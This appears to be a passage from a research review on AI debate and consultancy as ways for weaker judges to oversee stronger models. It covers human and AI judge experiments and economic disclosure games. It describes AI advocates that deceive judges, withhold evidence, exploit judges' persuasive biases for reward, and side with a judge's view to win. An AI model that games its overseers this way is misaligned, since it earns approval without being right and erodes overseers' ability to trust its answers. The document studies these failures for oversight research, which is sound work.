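*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested whether debate can correct beliefs that judges already hold. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. About half the participants held a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a specific point, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

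Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single advocate, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

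These changes exaggerate debate's advantage over a single advocate because the debate group started ten points lower. It finished only nine points higher, a difference too small to be conclusive with groups of this size.

A false prior belief is a truth-correlated error, which debate reduced but did not remove. Debate raised accuracy from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent among people with a false general belief, and from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent among those with a true one. A debater who knew that the judge held a false general belief would have won 56 per cent of the time by defending the false statement. Only 45 people held a false general belief, so the true figure could be above or below 50 per cent.

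The researchers repeated the experiment with AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. The table shows the accuracy of six of these judges when they were not told what to believe.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
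| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. These results are more mixed than the study's title suggests. Most of the models could also answer many of the questions correctly before the debate, so debate had less to correct than it did with people.

To make the comparison closer, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate, and this fell to 8.1 per cent afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. The researchers told the models to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if they met strong enough reasons, so these figures may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

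Adding judges helped people more than it helped AI models. When the researchers combined the votes of three people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

Discussion among copies of the same model even favoured wrong answers. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but in the minority abandoned their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges who were wrong and in the minority corrected theirs only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The mixed panels also used different personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas caused the difference.

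### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Truth could also have an advantage, even with an imperfect judge, if models argue less convincingly for claims they do not believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four did better when defending the position they had originally chosen.

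Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the questions had no correct answers, so the result concerns belief, not truth. A debater defending a mistaken belief would have the same advantage. Two models trained on similar data may well share a mistaken belief, and whichever one defended it would then have the advantage.

Another possible explanation is that the judge shares the debaters' views, which would make them win more often with their own positions even if they argued equally well for both. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same position in about 85 per cent of the debates on a given question, regardless of which model defended it. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant.

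When the models could choose a side and were told that the judge probably disagreed with them, they often defended the judge's view instead of their own. Arguing sincerely may help a debater, but a debater rewarded for winning would stop doing so whenever agreeing with the judge helped more.

### Prompted debaters and trained ones

The debaters in all these experiments followed written instructions, and winning or losing did not change how they argued in later debates. Liu and colleagues told their models which device to use. The debaters in the October 2026 study of prior beliefs defended assigned statements without knowing what the judge believed. Neither group could learn which falsehoods a particular judge was most likely to accept.

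Training could therefore lead to larger errors than those measured, because a debater could learn to drop the devices that fail, combine those that work and save them for the questions where they help a false answer most. Training could also make honest debaters better at exposing these tactics, so the true answer could end up winning more or less often. The detective study suggests that a simple search can find a judge's weak points. Liu and colleagues only regenerated debates until a device swayed one of six AI models, and the resulting debates swayed people too.

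## One advocate or two before an exploitable judge

When both debaters adopt a confident tone, the effects cancel. In consultancy, the advocate has no opponent and keeps the full advantage of a persuasive device.

### What a lone advocate earns from a falsehood

Let *c* be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and *f* the chance that the judge accepts a false one, each argued as persuasively as the advocate can. If the advocate receives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is *c* for a correct answer and *f* for a false one, a difference of *c* − *f* in favor of being right.

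The rate *f* is the judge's false-positive rate on the best available false argument, which can be far higher than its rate on ordinary mistakes. If a judge accepts 20 per cent of wrong solutions overall but 90 per cent of those with short, tidy working, a trained advocate faces an *f* of 0.9. Nobody in the game gains by lowering *f*, because the advocate gets more reward when it rises and a frozen judge does not adapt.

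An advocate that knows the right answer will give it as long as *f* is below *c*. But often the advocate doesn't know, and then a false answer earns *f* while admitting failure earns nothing. If a model solves 60 per cent of its problems and the judge has *c* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, the model's average reward is 0.65. Learning to solve another 10 per cent of the problems would add 0.075. Learning a way to exploit the judge that raised *f* to 0.6 would add 0.16 without improving any answers, and would then reduce the gain from solving another 10 per cent to 0.035.

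Truth-independent errors therefore do more damage in consultancy than in debate. A judge's bias toward a confident tone may not change whether a lone advocate chooses a known truth or a known falsehood, but it makes every bluff more rewarding.

### What an opponent adds

In the counting problem, suppose that when Alice argues plainly and alone, the judge accepts her answer with log-odds of 1 if it is 400 and −1 if it is 300. A confident tone shifts the log-odds by 1.5 in favor of whoever uses it, and a flaw that Bob points out lowers Alice's log-odds by 2 if the judge believes him.

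| What the judge hears | Accepts 400 | Rejects 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, arguing plainly | 73% | 73% |
| Alice alone, sounding confident | 92% | 38% |
| Alice and Bob, both sounding confident | 73% | 73% |
| Both confident; Bob shows the real flaw in 300 | 73% | 95% |
| Both confident; Bob shows the real flaw in 300 and invents one in 400 | 27% | 95% |

Bob's tone cancels Alice's, and his critique exposes the double subtraction. But his reward is the same whether he turns the judge against 400 or 300, so he will invent a flaw in the correct answer if the judge cannot tell it from a real one. Alice still does better with 400, which wins 27 per cent of the time against 5 per cent for 300. But her expected payoff is only 0.22 higher when she is right than when she is wrong, compared with 0.30 when she sounded confident and had no opponent. With this judge, adding an opponent improves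 soundness but reduces completeness and weakens the incentive to be right.

The result is worse if the judge's error is truth-correlated. A judge who distrusts long calculations might believe an objection to the extra step in the calculation for 400 that would make no sense against 300. If Alice lost more than 4 because of that objection, she would do better to defend 300.

### Assigned and open consultancy as baselines

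Most experiments compare the two games by the judge's accuracy, which depends on how often the advocate argues for the wrong answer. The advocate does this half the time in assigned consultancy, but much less often in open consultancy, where a capable model usually chooses the correct answer.

Whether debate is more accurate than a lone advocate can depend on the share of answers that are correct. A judge might accept 95 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of false ones from a lone advocate, but 85 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of false ones when an opponent also speaks. If half the answers are correct, the judge is right 62.5 per cent of the time without an opponent and 77.5 per cent with one, so debate leads by 15 points. If 90 per cent of the answers are correct, the same judge is right 88.5 per cent of the time without an opponent and 83.5 per cent with one, so debate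 trails by 5 points.

For training, *c* − *f* is the more useful number, and it is 0.25 without an opponent and 0.55 with one. Accuracy in assigned consultancy measures this gap directly, because it equals (1 + *c* − *f*)/2 when half the answers are wrong. Accuracy in open consultancy can hide the gap, because a judge who accepts everything is right as often as the advocate is.

Assigned consultancy has a different weakness because it measures *f* across all questions. An advocate that chooses its own answers makes mistakes mainly on hard questions, where the judge may be easier to fool. Neither version measures the *f* that training would reach unless the advocate has been able to search for its best false arguments.

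### Experiments with people and prompted models

The first clear evidence that debate could beat consultancy came from an experiment with human debaters and judges. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories and judge one another. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software checked. The judge decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

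Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 assigned consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that flaws in the questions limited achievable accuracy to about 92.5 per cent. Consultancies lasted longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7, although consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did. Judges can give some weight to a claim that an opponent leaves unchallenged, but they have no such reason to trust a lone advocate.

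Consultants defending a false answer fooled judges 40 per cent of the time. If they defended true and false answers equally often, judges accepted about 88 per cent of the true ones, so *c* − *f* is about 0.48.

GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who accepted only 13 per cent of its false answers and 74 per cent of its true ones. With GPT-4 as the advocate, judges were right 80 per cent of the time in consultancy and 78 per cent in debate, which is not a significant difference. The advantage of having an opponent thus appeared only with advocates who could deceive the judge. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is loose, because the researchers added consultancy and the AI players partway through the study and the participants changed over time.

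Michael and colleagues also found that in 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 33 per cent the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides. If the players were more skilled, judges would presumably find it harder to extract evidence from dishonest consultants, and honest debaters would overlook less. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the study could not rule out that its dishonest debaters had missed a strategy that would have beaten the judge.

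In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models to test how the players' skill affects the judge's accuracy on the same kind of reading questions. To make a player more persuasive without training it, they generated several arguments and kept the most convincing one. They rated the players' skill from their wins and losses. More skilled debaters made the judge more accurate, but more skilled consultants made it less accurate. The judge reached 75.6 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5 per cent for a judge that could read the story.

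The consultants gained more from this selection when they defended false answers, so for a lone advocate *f* rises faster than *c*. Khan and colleagues think ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, which left more room to improve at defending wrong answers.

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of equal or lesser ability judged. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. A harder test was whether it beat a judge who simply answered the question alone:

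- On reading tasks, where the judge could not see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the article helped more.
- On mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, where debaters and judge had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemini Pro 1.5 and the small Gemma model did better alone.

Much of debate's lead over assigned consultancy on the second group of tasks therefore comes from the harm a misleading advocate does to the judge in consultancy, so the lead is not evidence that the judge learned much from the debate.

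Kenton and colleagues then examined open consultancy by keeping only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given. The model was right on 88 per cent of the reading questions and 71 per cent of those with images. Judges were about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong, so *c* and *f* were close together. Training on these verdicts would give a model almost no incentive to be right, and would tend to reinforce whatever answers it already gave.

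In *open debate*, one debater defends the model's own choice and the opponent must defend the alternative. Judges then rejected wrong choices much more often, but accepted right ones somewhat less often. Because most choices were right, this did not always improve overall accuracy. On reading tasks, open consultancy was more accurate than open debate, as in the example where debate trailed by five points, even though open debate gave the better training signal.

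The debaters' skill mattered less in this study than in the one by Khan and colleagues. Stronger debaters raised accuracy on reading tasks but made little difference on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Three rounds of debate were no better than one.

### Training debaters and consultants

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained both debaters and consultants. They first addressed a problem with the earlier comparisons, whose AI judges were too credulous. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, and the judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time.

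A judge that tends to agree guarantees a poor result for assigned consultancy. If half of all answers are false and the judge accepts 90 per cent of them all, then *f*, the share of false answers it accepts, is at least 0.8, and accuracy cannot exceed 60 per cent whatever the consultants argue. The same tendency does less harm in a debate, where the judge cannot agree with both sides. Because of this bias, Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, so that it would start from a 50 per cent chance that a consultant is right, and did not update it on the players' arguments afterwards.

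The players were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, played the session to the end from each, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The reward did not use the correct answers.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 reading questions. Consultancy training made no detectable difference to accuracy, but it made the consultants more convincing, raising the share of sessions they won from 36 to 50 per cent.

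A judge's accuracy can stay flat while the reward for arguing for false answers grows. If *c* − *f* stays the same while the average acceptance rate rises by 14 points, both *c* and *f* must have risen by 14 points. The judge's average accuracy in consultancy was 68 per cent, so *f* would have risen from roughly 18 to 32 per cent. One would expect this if the consultant had learned a persuasive device that works whether or not the answer is true, with no opponent to cancel its effect.

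The players' speeches are consistent with this. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained consultants quoted about 70 per cent fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quoted text in their second speech repeated the first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same players, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98). Its ranking of the consultants matched much less closely (0.51), apparently because they had learned what persuaded the original judge in particular.

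To find out which part of debate helps, Arnesen and colleagues added two formats between consultancy and debate.

| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having read the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

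Hearing the other side accounts for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. Replies account for at most two, and perhaps none, since the debaters were also trained differently from the consultants. Judges were just as accurate in debates without replies. This fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, which relies mainly on refutation. However, the models were small, and the judge's main handicap was missing text, which a second speaker can supply without refuting the first.

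### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Human judges of debates reached up to 88 per cent accuracy in the study by Khan and colleagues, but the debates were about unfamiliar stories, on which nobody holds strong prior opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 instead in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics to judge claims after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one assigned consultant. Each format had 448 sessions.

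| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate finished 10 points ahead overall, 15 among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). A later version, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds claims about climate change and reports a 4 to 10 point advantage for debate across the two topics.

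It would be easy to conclude that debate works less well on sceptics, but it raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to a lone advocate. Pooling the acceptance rates that Rahman and colleagues report gives the following figures:

| Judges | Accepted a true consultant | Accepted a false consultant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 63% |
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% |
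| Sceptical | 82% | 53% |

Sceptics were harder to fool, so they had less to gain from hearing an opposing advocate. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up in about 60 per cent of sessions with a consultant arguing for the wrong one. The difference in debate's advantage between the groups may be due to chance. Each group had only 34 people, and the difference was not statistically significant in a model that accounted for repeated sessions by the same person (*p* = 0.13).

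### When the critic knows more than the judge

A second speaker helps only if it has something to tell the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming, mathematics and logic puzzles with checkable answers. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker model from the same family gave the verdict. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution.

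The judge's score is macro-F1, which measures performance on correct and wrong solutions separately and averages the two. If 60.8 per cent of solutions are correct, accepting everything gives an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table also includes a judge shown the solution with no defence or critique.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
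| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

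Debate significantly outperformed consultancy in five of the eight cases: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on maths and code, and gpt-oss on maths. In those five, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge can check the critic's claims. The judges that gained nothing either were already as good as the critic or summarised its arguments without testing them. This explanation is suggestive, but it was fitted to the results of eight cases and cannot establish a general rule.

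The measured gain from debate also depends on the baseline. On maths, all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone, and transcripts showed the proposer persuading judges to agree. When debate is compared with the undefended solution, the gpt-oss judge's gain disappears (0.746 against 0.750), and the larger Qwen pairing's gain on maths shrinks from 0.155 to 0.049. On code and logic, the strongest pairings keep large gains against either baseline.

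The published figures for the larger Qwen pairing on code are detailed enough to recover *c* and *f*. The judge accepted about 95 per cent of correct solutions in both games, but it accepted about 62 per cent of wrong solutions in consultancy and 33 per cent in debate. The critic therefore nearly doubled the reward for being right without making the judge reject more correct answers, which is a risk of adding an opponent.

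However, this critic was free to agree and was not rewarded for changing the judge's mind. A commenter on the study objected that the setup was closer to an elaborate grader than to adversarial debate, and that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because consultancy judges accept more often. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. They responded to the second by recalculating the results with Youden's J, which equals *c* − *f*, and all five gains remained significant.

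Replies again added little, since the judge did about as well with a solution and one critique as with a full debate. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the critic's own assessment, which the judge often seems to have adopted whether or not it was sound. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564. Critics probably err more often on harder questions, so part of the drop would have occurred anyway.

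A judge that copies the critic can do no better than the critic and inherits its systematic errors. In these experiments, the critic and the judge also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that the critic would never point out.

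## Disclosure games and receivers who do not infer the worst

An advocate can mislead a judge without saying anything false by withholding key evidence, as some dishonest consultants did in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Economists study this in *disclosure games*, where a sender holds evidence that it can withhold but cannot forge. A receiver sees what the sender discloses and forms a belief, which the sender wants to be as favourable as possible.

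The usual example is a seller who knows how good a product is. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman with several pieces of data, who may report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. This rule would hold if the buyer could test every claim in a demonstration, or if the law punished false advertising. AI debates in which software checks the debaters' quotations have a similar rule.

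### Why silence unravels

Suppose a product's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the seller can prove the number at no cost. The seller's payoff equals the quality the buyer expects.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average quality, 0.5. Every seller above 0.5 would then gain by disclosing. Once they do, only the lower half stays silent, and its average quality is 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better to disclose too, which lowers the average among silent sellers to 0.125. Each round of this reasoning halves the range of sellers who stay silent, and after ten rounds only those below 0.001 are left. In equilibrium, every seller with quality above 0 discloses, and a seller with quality 0 is indifferent.

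Economists call this process *unravelling*. They usually credit the argument to Milgrom and to Sanford Grossman, who also published a version in 1981.

In this equilibrium, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that a seller withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The buyer treats vague claims the same way. If a seller proves only that quality is at least 0.3, the buyer assumes that it is exactly 0.3, so a seller with quality 0.6 does better to prove the exact figure.

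With such a buyer, a single interested party reveals everything, so no opponent is needed. But the result depends on free communication and on the buyer being able to detect when the seller has withheld something. The buyer must also think through the seller's incentives, which not every buyer does.

### Receivers who take silence at face value

Now suppose a share λ of buyers are naive. They infer nothing from silence and still expect a quality of 0.5. The other buyers reason correctly, and the seller's payoff is the average belief across both groups.

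Let *t* be the quality below which sellers stay silent. Silent sellers are then spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so sophisticated buyers expect *t*/2 from them, while naive buyers expect 1/2. The average belief after silence is

λ/2 + (1 − λ)*t*/2

A seller with quality exactly *t* must be indifferent between silence and disclosure, which would bring a payoff of *t*. Therefore

*t* = λ/2 + (1 − λ)*t*/2

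Doubling both sides and collecting the terms in *t* gives *t*(1 + λ) = λ, so

*t* = λ/(1 + λ)

| Share of naive buyers (λ) | Sellers who stay silent | Average quality of silent sellers | Naive buyers' overestimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | – |
| 1/10 | Those below 1/11 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1/2 | Those below 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Those below 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The formula also covers a single receiver if the sender thinks the receiver is naive with probability λ. It also covers a receiver who is always partly sceptical and whose belief lies between the two beliefs.

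In the terms used for debates, this is a truth-correlated error, because it raises the payoff only of sellers whose product is worse than buyers assume. A seller with quality 0.9, for example, gains nothing from it. But silence increases gradually with the number of naive buyers, without the sudden reversal seen in a debate between two answers.

Sophisticated buyers also lose information. If half of buyers are naive, the sophisticated half correctly expect a silent seller's product to have an average quality of 0.17, but they can no longer tell a worthless product from one with quality 0.3.

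Teaching buyers to be sceptical always reduces concealment in this example, but it need not do so in a market where firms also compete on price. In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) model such a market with naive consumers and conclude that campaigns to educate them may encourage exploitation and reduce social welfare. Mandatory disclosure laws restore efficiency in their model but shift some of the gains from consumers to firms.

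### Costly evidence and missing evidence

Even if every receiver is sophisticated, unravelling can stop early when disclosure is costly. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied this case. If proving quality costs the seller *c*, a seller at the threshold quality *t* earns *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent, so sellers below 2*c* stay silent. With a cost of 0.1, that is the bottom fifth. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give two examples of such costs. A firm may pay lawyers to sort and redact documents, and a drinks maker's ingredient list may reveal a secret recipe to competitors.

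Another cause is that the sender may have no evidence, as in a model by Ronald Dye (1985). A seller without evidence cannot prove that there is none, so a seller with bad news can pretend to be in the same position. Suppose the seller has evidence with probability *p*. Silence then comes partly from sellers with nothing to show, whose quality averages 1/2, and partly from sellers hiding a quality below *t*. The threshold is the point at which *t* equals the average quality of the two groups combined. For the uniform example this works out as

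*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

If three quarters of sellers have evidence, the threshold is 1/3. A quarter of all sellers are then silent because they have no evidence, and another quarter because they are hiding theirs. The two groups' average qualities are 1/2 and 1/6, so silent sellers average 1/3, which matches the threshold.

The threshold is the same as when half of buyers are naive and every seller has evidence, but here buyers are right, on average, to expect 1/3 from a silent seller. The concealment hurts sellers without evidence, because buyers expect 1/3 from them when their true average is 1/2. A buyer who assumed the worst about every silent seller would underestimate these sellers even more, and would be wrong more often. Kartik and colleagues point out that, of all the thresholds sellers could use, the equilibrium threshold makes buyers expect the least from a silent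 seller.

Penalties for concealment work in the opposite direction. In 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury over 11 years. In the example where half of buyers are naive and evidence is always available, a penalty of 0.25 on silence is enough to restore full disclosure. If every other seller disclosed, a seller with quality 0 could raise buyers' average belief about its quality from 0 to 0.25 by staying silent, and the penalty cancels that gain.

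### When competition can replace scepticism

A sender with opposite interests can also protect a naive receiver. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the receiver is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. If the receiver is unsophisticated or not well informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

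To see why, suppose every buyer is naive, and add a rival who wants buyers to expect low quality. The rival knows the true quality and can prove it as easily as the seller can. If quality is 0.2, the rival proves it, and if it is 0.8, the seller does. Either way, buyers learn the truth without having to infer anything from the other party's silence.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants the receiver to know it. A mistaken belief then cannot survive in equilibrium, because that sender would do better to disclose the evidence. The number of senders makes no difference by itself. If two senders both wanted buyers to expect high quality, both would stay silent whenever quality was below 0.5, and so would ten senders with the same aim.

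Opposed interests on most questions are therefore not enough to keep a naive receiver informed. A seller and a rival disagree about whose product is better, but if both products share a hidden defect, each may prefer that buyers never hear of it. Competition then leaves a naive buyer as badly informed about the defect as a single seller would. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that good decisions in such settings require both competition and a sceptical receiver. They identify one other case where competition can make up for a receiver's lack of sophistication, when the receiver is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

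The senders must also be able to prove what they know and unable to fake proof. Vaccari (2023) requires that senders be well informed and that misreporting be prohibitively expensive. If the seller could forge proof that quality is 0.7, a naive buyer would have to choose between the forgery and the rival's genuine proof that quality is 0.2, with both looking equally good.

Full proof of every claim is not always necessary, however. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied several informed speakers who talk in sequence and can prove only some of what they say. They found that the receiver can learn the full truth with surprisingly little provability, even when knowing only that the speakers' preferences conflict. This requires less proof than the example with naive buyers, but more of the receiver, who must apply a suitable rule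 of inference to what the speakers say.

That example also assumes that the receiver understands evidence once someone presents it. The naive buyer misinterprets only silence. A judge who sees the true calculation and still prefers a shorter false one makes a different error, which disclosure by the other side does not correct.

### Opponents with different information

The rival in the example always has the same evidence as the seller. Suppose instead that the seller always has the evidence, the rival has it only 80 per cent of the time, and half of buyers are naive. The seller still hides any quality below 1/3. When the rival has the evidence, buyers learn the truth whatever the seller does, so the seller's choice matters only when the rival has none, and that choice is the same as it would be without a rival. The rival reduces the share of cases in which buyers don't learn the quality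 from 1 in 3 to 1 in 15, but doesn't make the seller disclose more.

Kartik and colleagues prove a related result for sophisticated receivers. They note that in most earlier work on several senders, including that of Milgrom and Roberts, informed senders have identical information. In their model, each sender may have no evidence, and those who have some hold separate pieces about the same question. If disclosure is free, each sender uses the same threshold for disclosing evidence as it would alone. The receiver benefits from a second sender's evidence, but the first sender doesn't disclose any more than before.

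A cost of disclosure makes matters worse. A sender at the threshold knows that silence will leave the receiver with too low an opinion, but accepts this to avoid the cost. If a second sender will also provide evidence, the first expects that evidence to move the receiver's belief closer to the truth on average, partly correcting the low opinion without the first sender having to disclose. The first sender therefore has less reason to disclose and stays silent more often. The same applies to the second sender.

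This happens even if the two senders have opposite interests. Kartik and colleagues show that the receiver can end up worse off with two opposed senders than with one, because the first sender discloses less and the second does not make up for the loss. They caution against assuming that adversarial procedures in litigation bring out more information.

When concealing evidence directly lowers a sender's payoff, the effect reverses. If the sender at the threshold stays silent, the receiver thinks too highly of that sender, and a second sender's evidence would tend to correct this. Hiding bad news becomes less attractive, so each sender discloses more, and the receiver always gains from an additional sender.

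### Silence in the laboratory

In real markets, it is hard to tell whether a firm is silent because disclosure is expensive, because it has no evidence, or because it expects customers not to infer the worst. Experimenters can rule out the first two explanations by making disclosure free and telling everyone that the sender has something to disclose.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment with a simple disclosure game. The sender sees a secret number and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing, and the receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers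 were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback.

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, built on this design with 173 participants in Nottingham. The numbers ran from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and participants played 30 rounds without feedback. In one version, a receiver faced a single sender. In the other, two senders each had their own number, and the receiver guessed both and named a preferred sender. Only one sender was paid in each round, and the preferred sender had a 75 per cent chance of being the one paid.

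| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed a 1 | 7% | 9% |
| Revealed a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Revealed a 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Revealed a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Revealed a 5 | 97% | 98% |
| Average withheld number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |

If unravelling were complete, senders would reveal every number from 2 upwards and receivers would guess 1 after silence. With a single sender, unravelling was about half complete. Senders revealed most numbers of 3 or more but hid most 2s. This was a sensible response because receivers guessed 2.29 on average after silence, which was slightly better for the sender than revealing a 2 but worse than revealing a 3.

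A fully naive receiver would guess 3 after silence, the average of all five numbers, and a receiver who knew how senders behaved would guess about 1.85. The actual average guess fits a mix of roughly 38 per cent naive receivers and the rest guessing 1.85, though most receivers probably fell somewhere in between. Sheth also asked receivers how often they thought senders revealed each number. Their answers implied an average guess of 1.99, so their beliefs about senders were only slightly too generous, and much of the error came from not acting on those beliefs.

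Experience makes receivers more sceptical. In Sheth's experiment, guesses after silence fell by about 0.017 per round, or half a point over 30 rounds, although nobody told participants how they were doing. In an auction experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1989), play approached full disclosure as buyers learned to assume the worst. Together with the effect of feedback in the study by Jin and colleagues, these results suggest that receivers can correct the error when they can find out what senders were hiding. The evidence is less reassuring for questions where the truth is never revealed.

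### Competition between senders in experiments

Competition increased disclosure in Sheth's experiment, mainly of the middle numbers. Senders had good reason to disclose, since receivers almost always preferred a sender who revealed a number to one who did not. But receivers' guesses after silence barely changed, even though the numbers senders still withheld were lower than before, so the average overestimate grew from 0.44 to 0.62.

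Receivers nevertheless earned more with two senders, because they had to guess less often and could avoid the silent sender. When Sheth removed the second advantage by counting both senders' numbers equally, the gain was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.054).

This competition differs from the kind Milgrom and Roberts had in mind. The two senders competed to be chosen, but neither could reveal the other's number, even if the other was hiding a 1. The experiment therefore shows that rivalry can encourage senders to volunteer information about themselves, but it does not test whether an informed opponent can protect a naive receiver.

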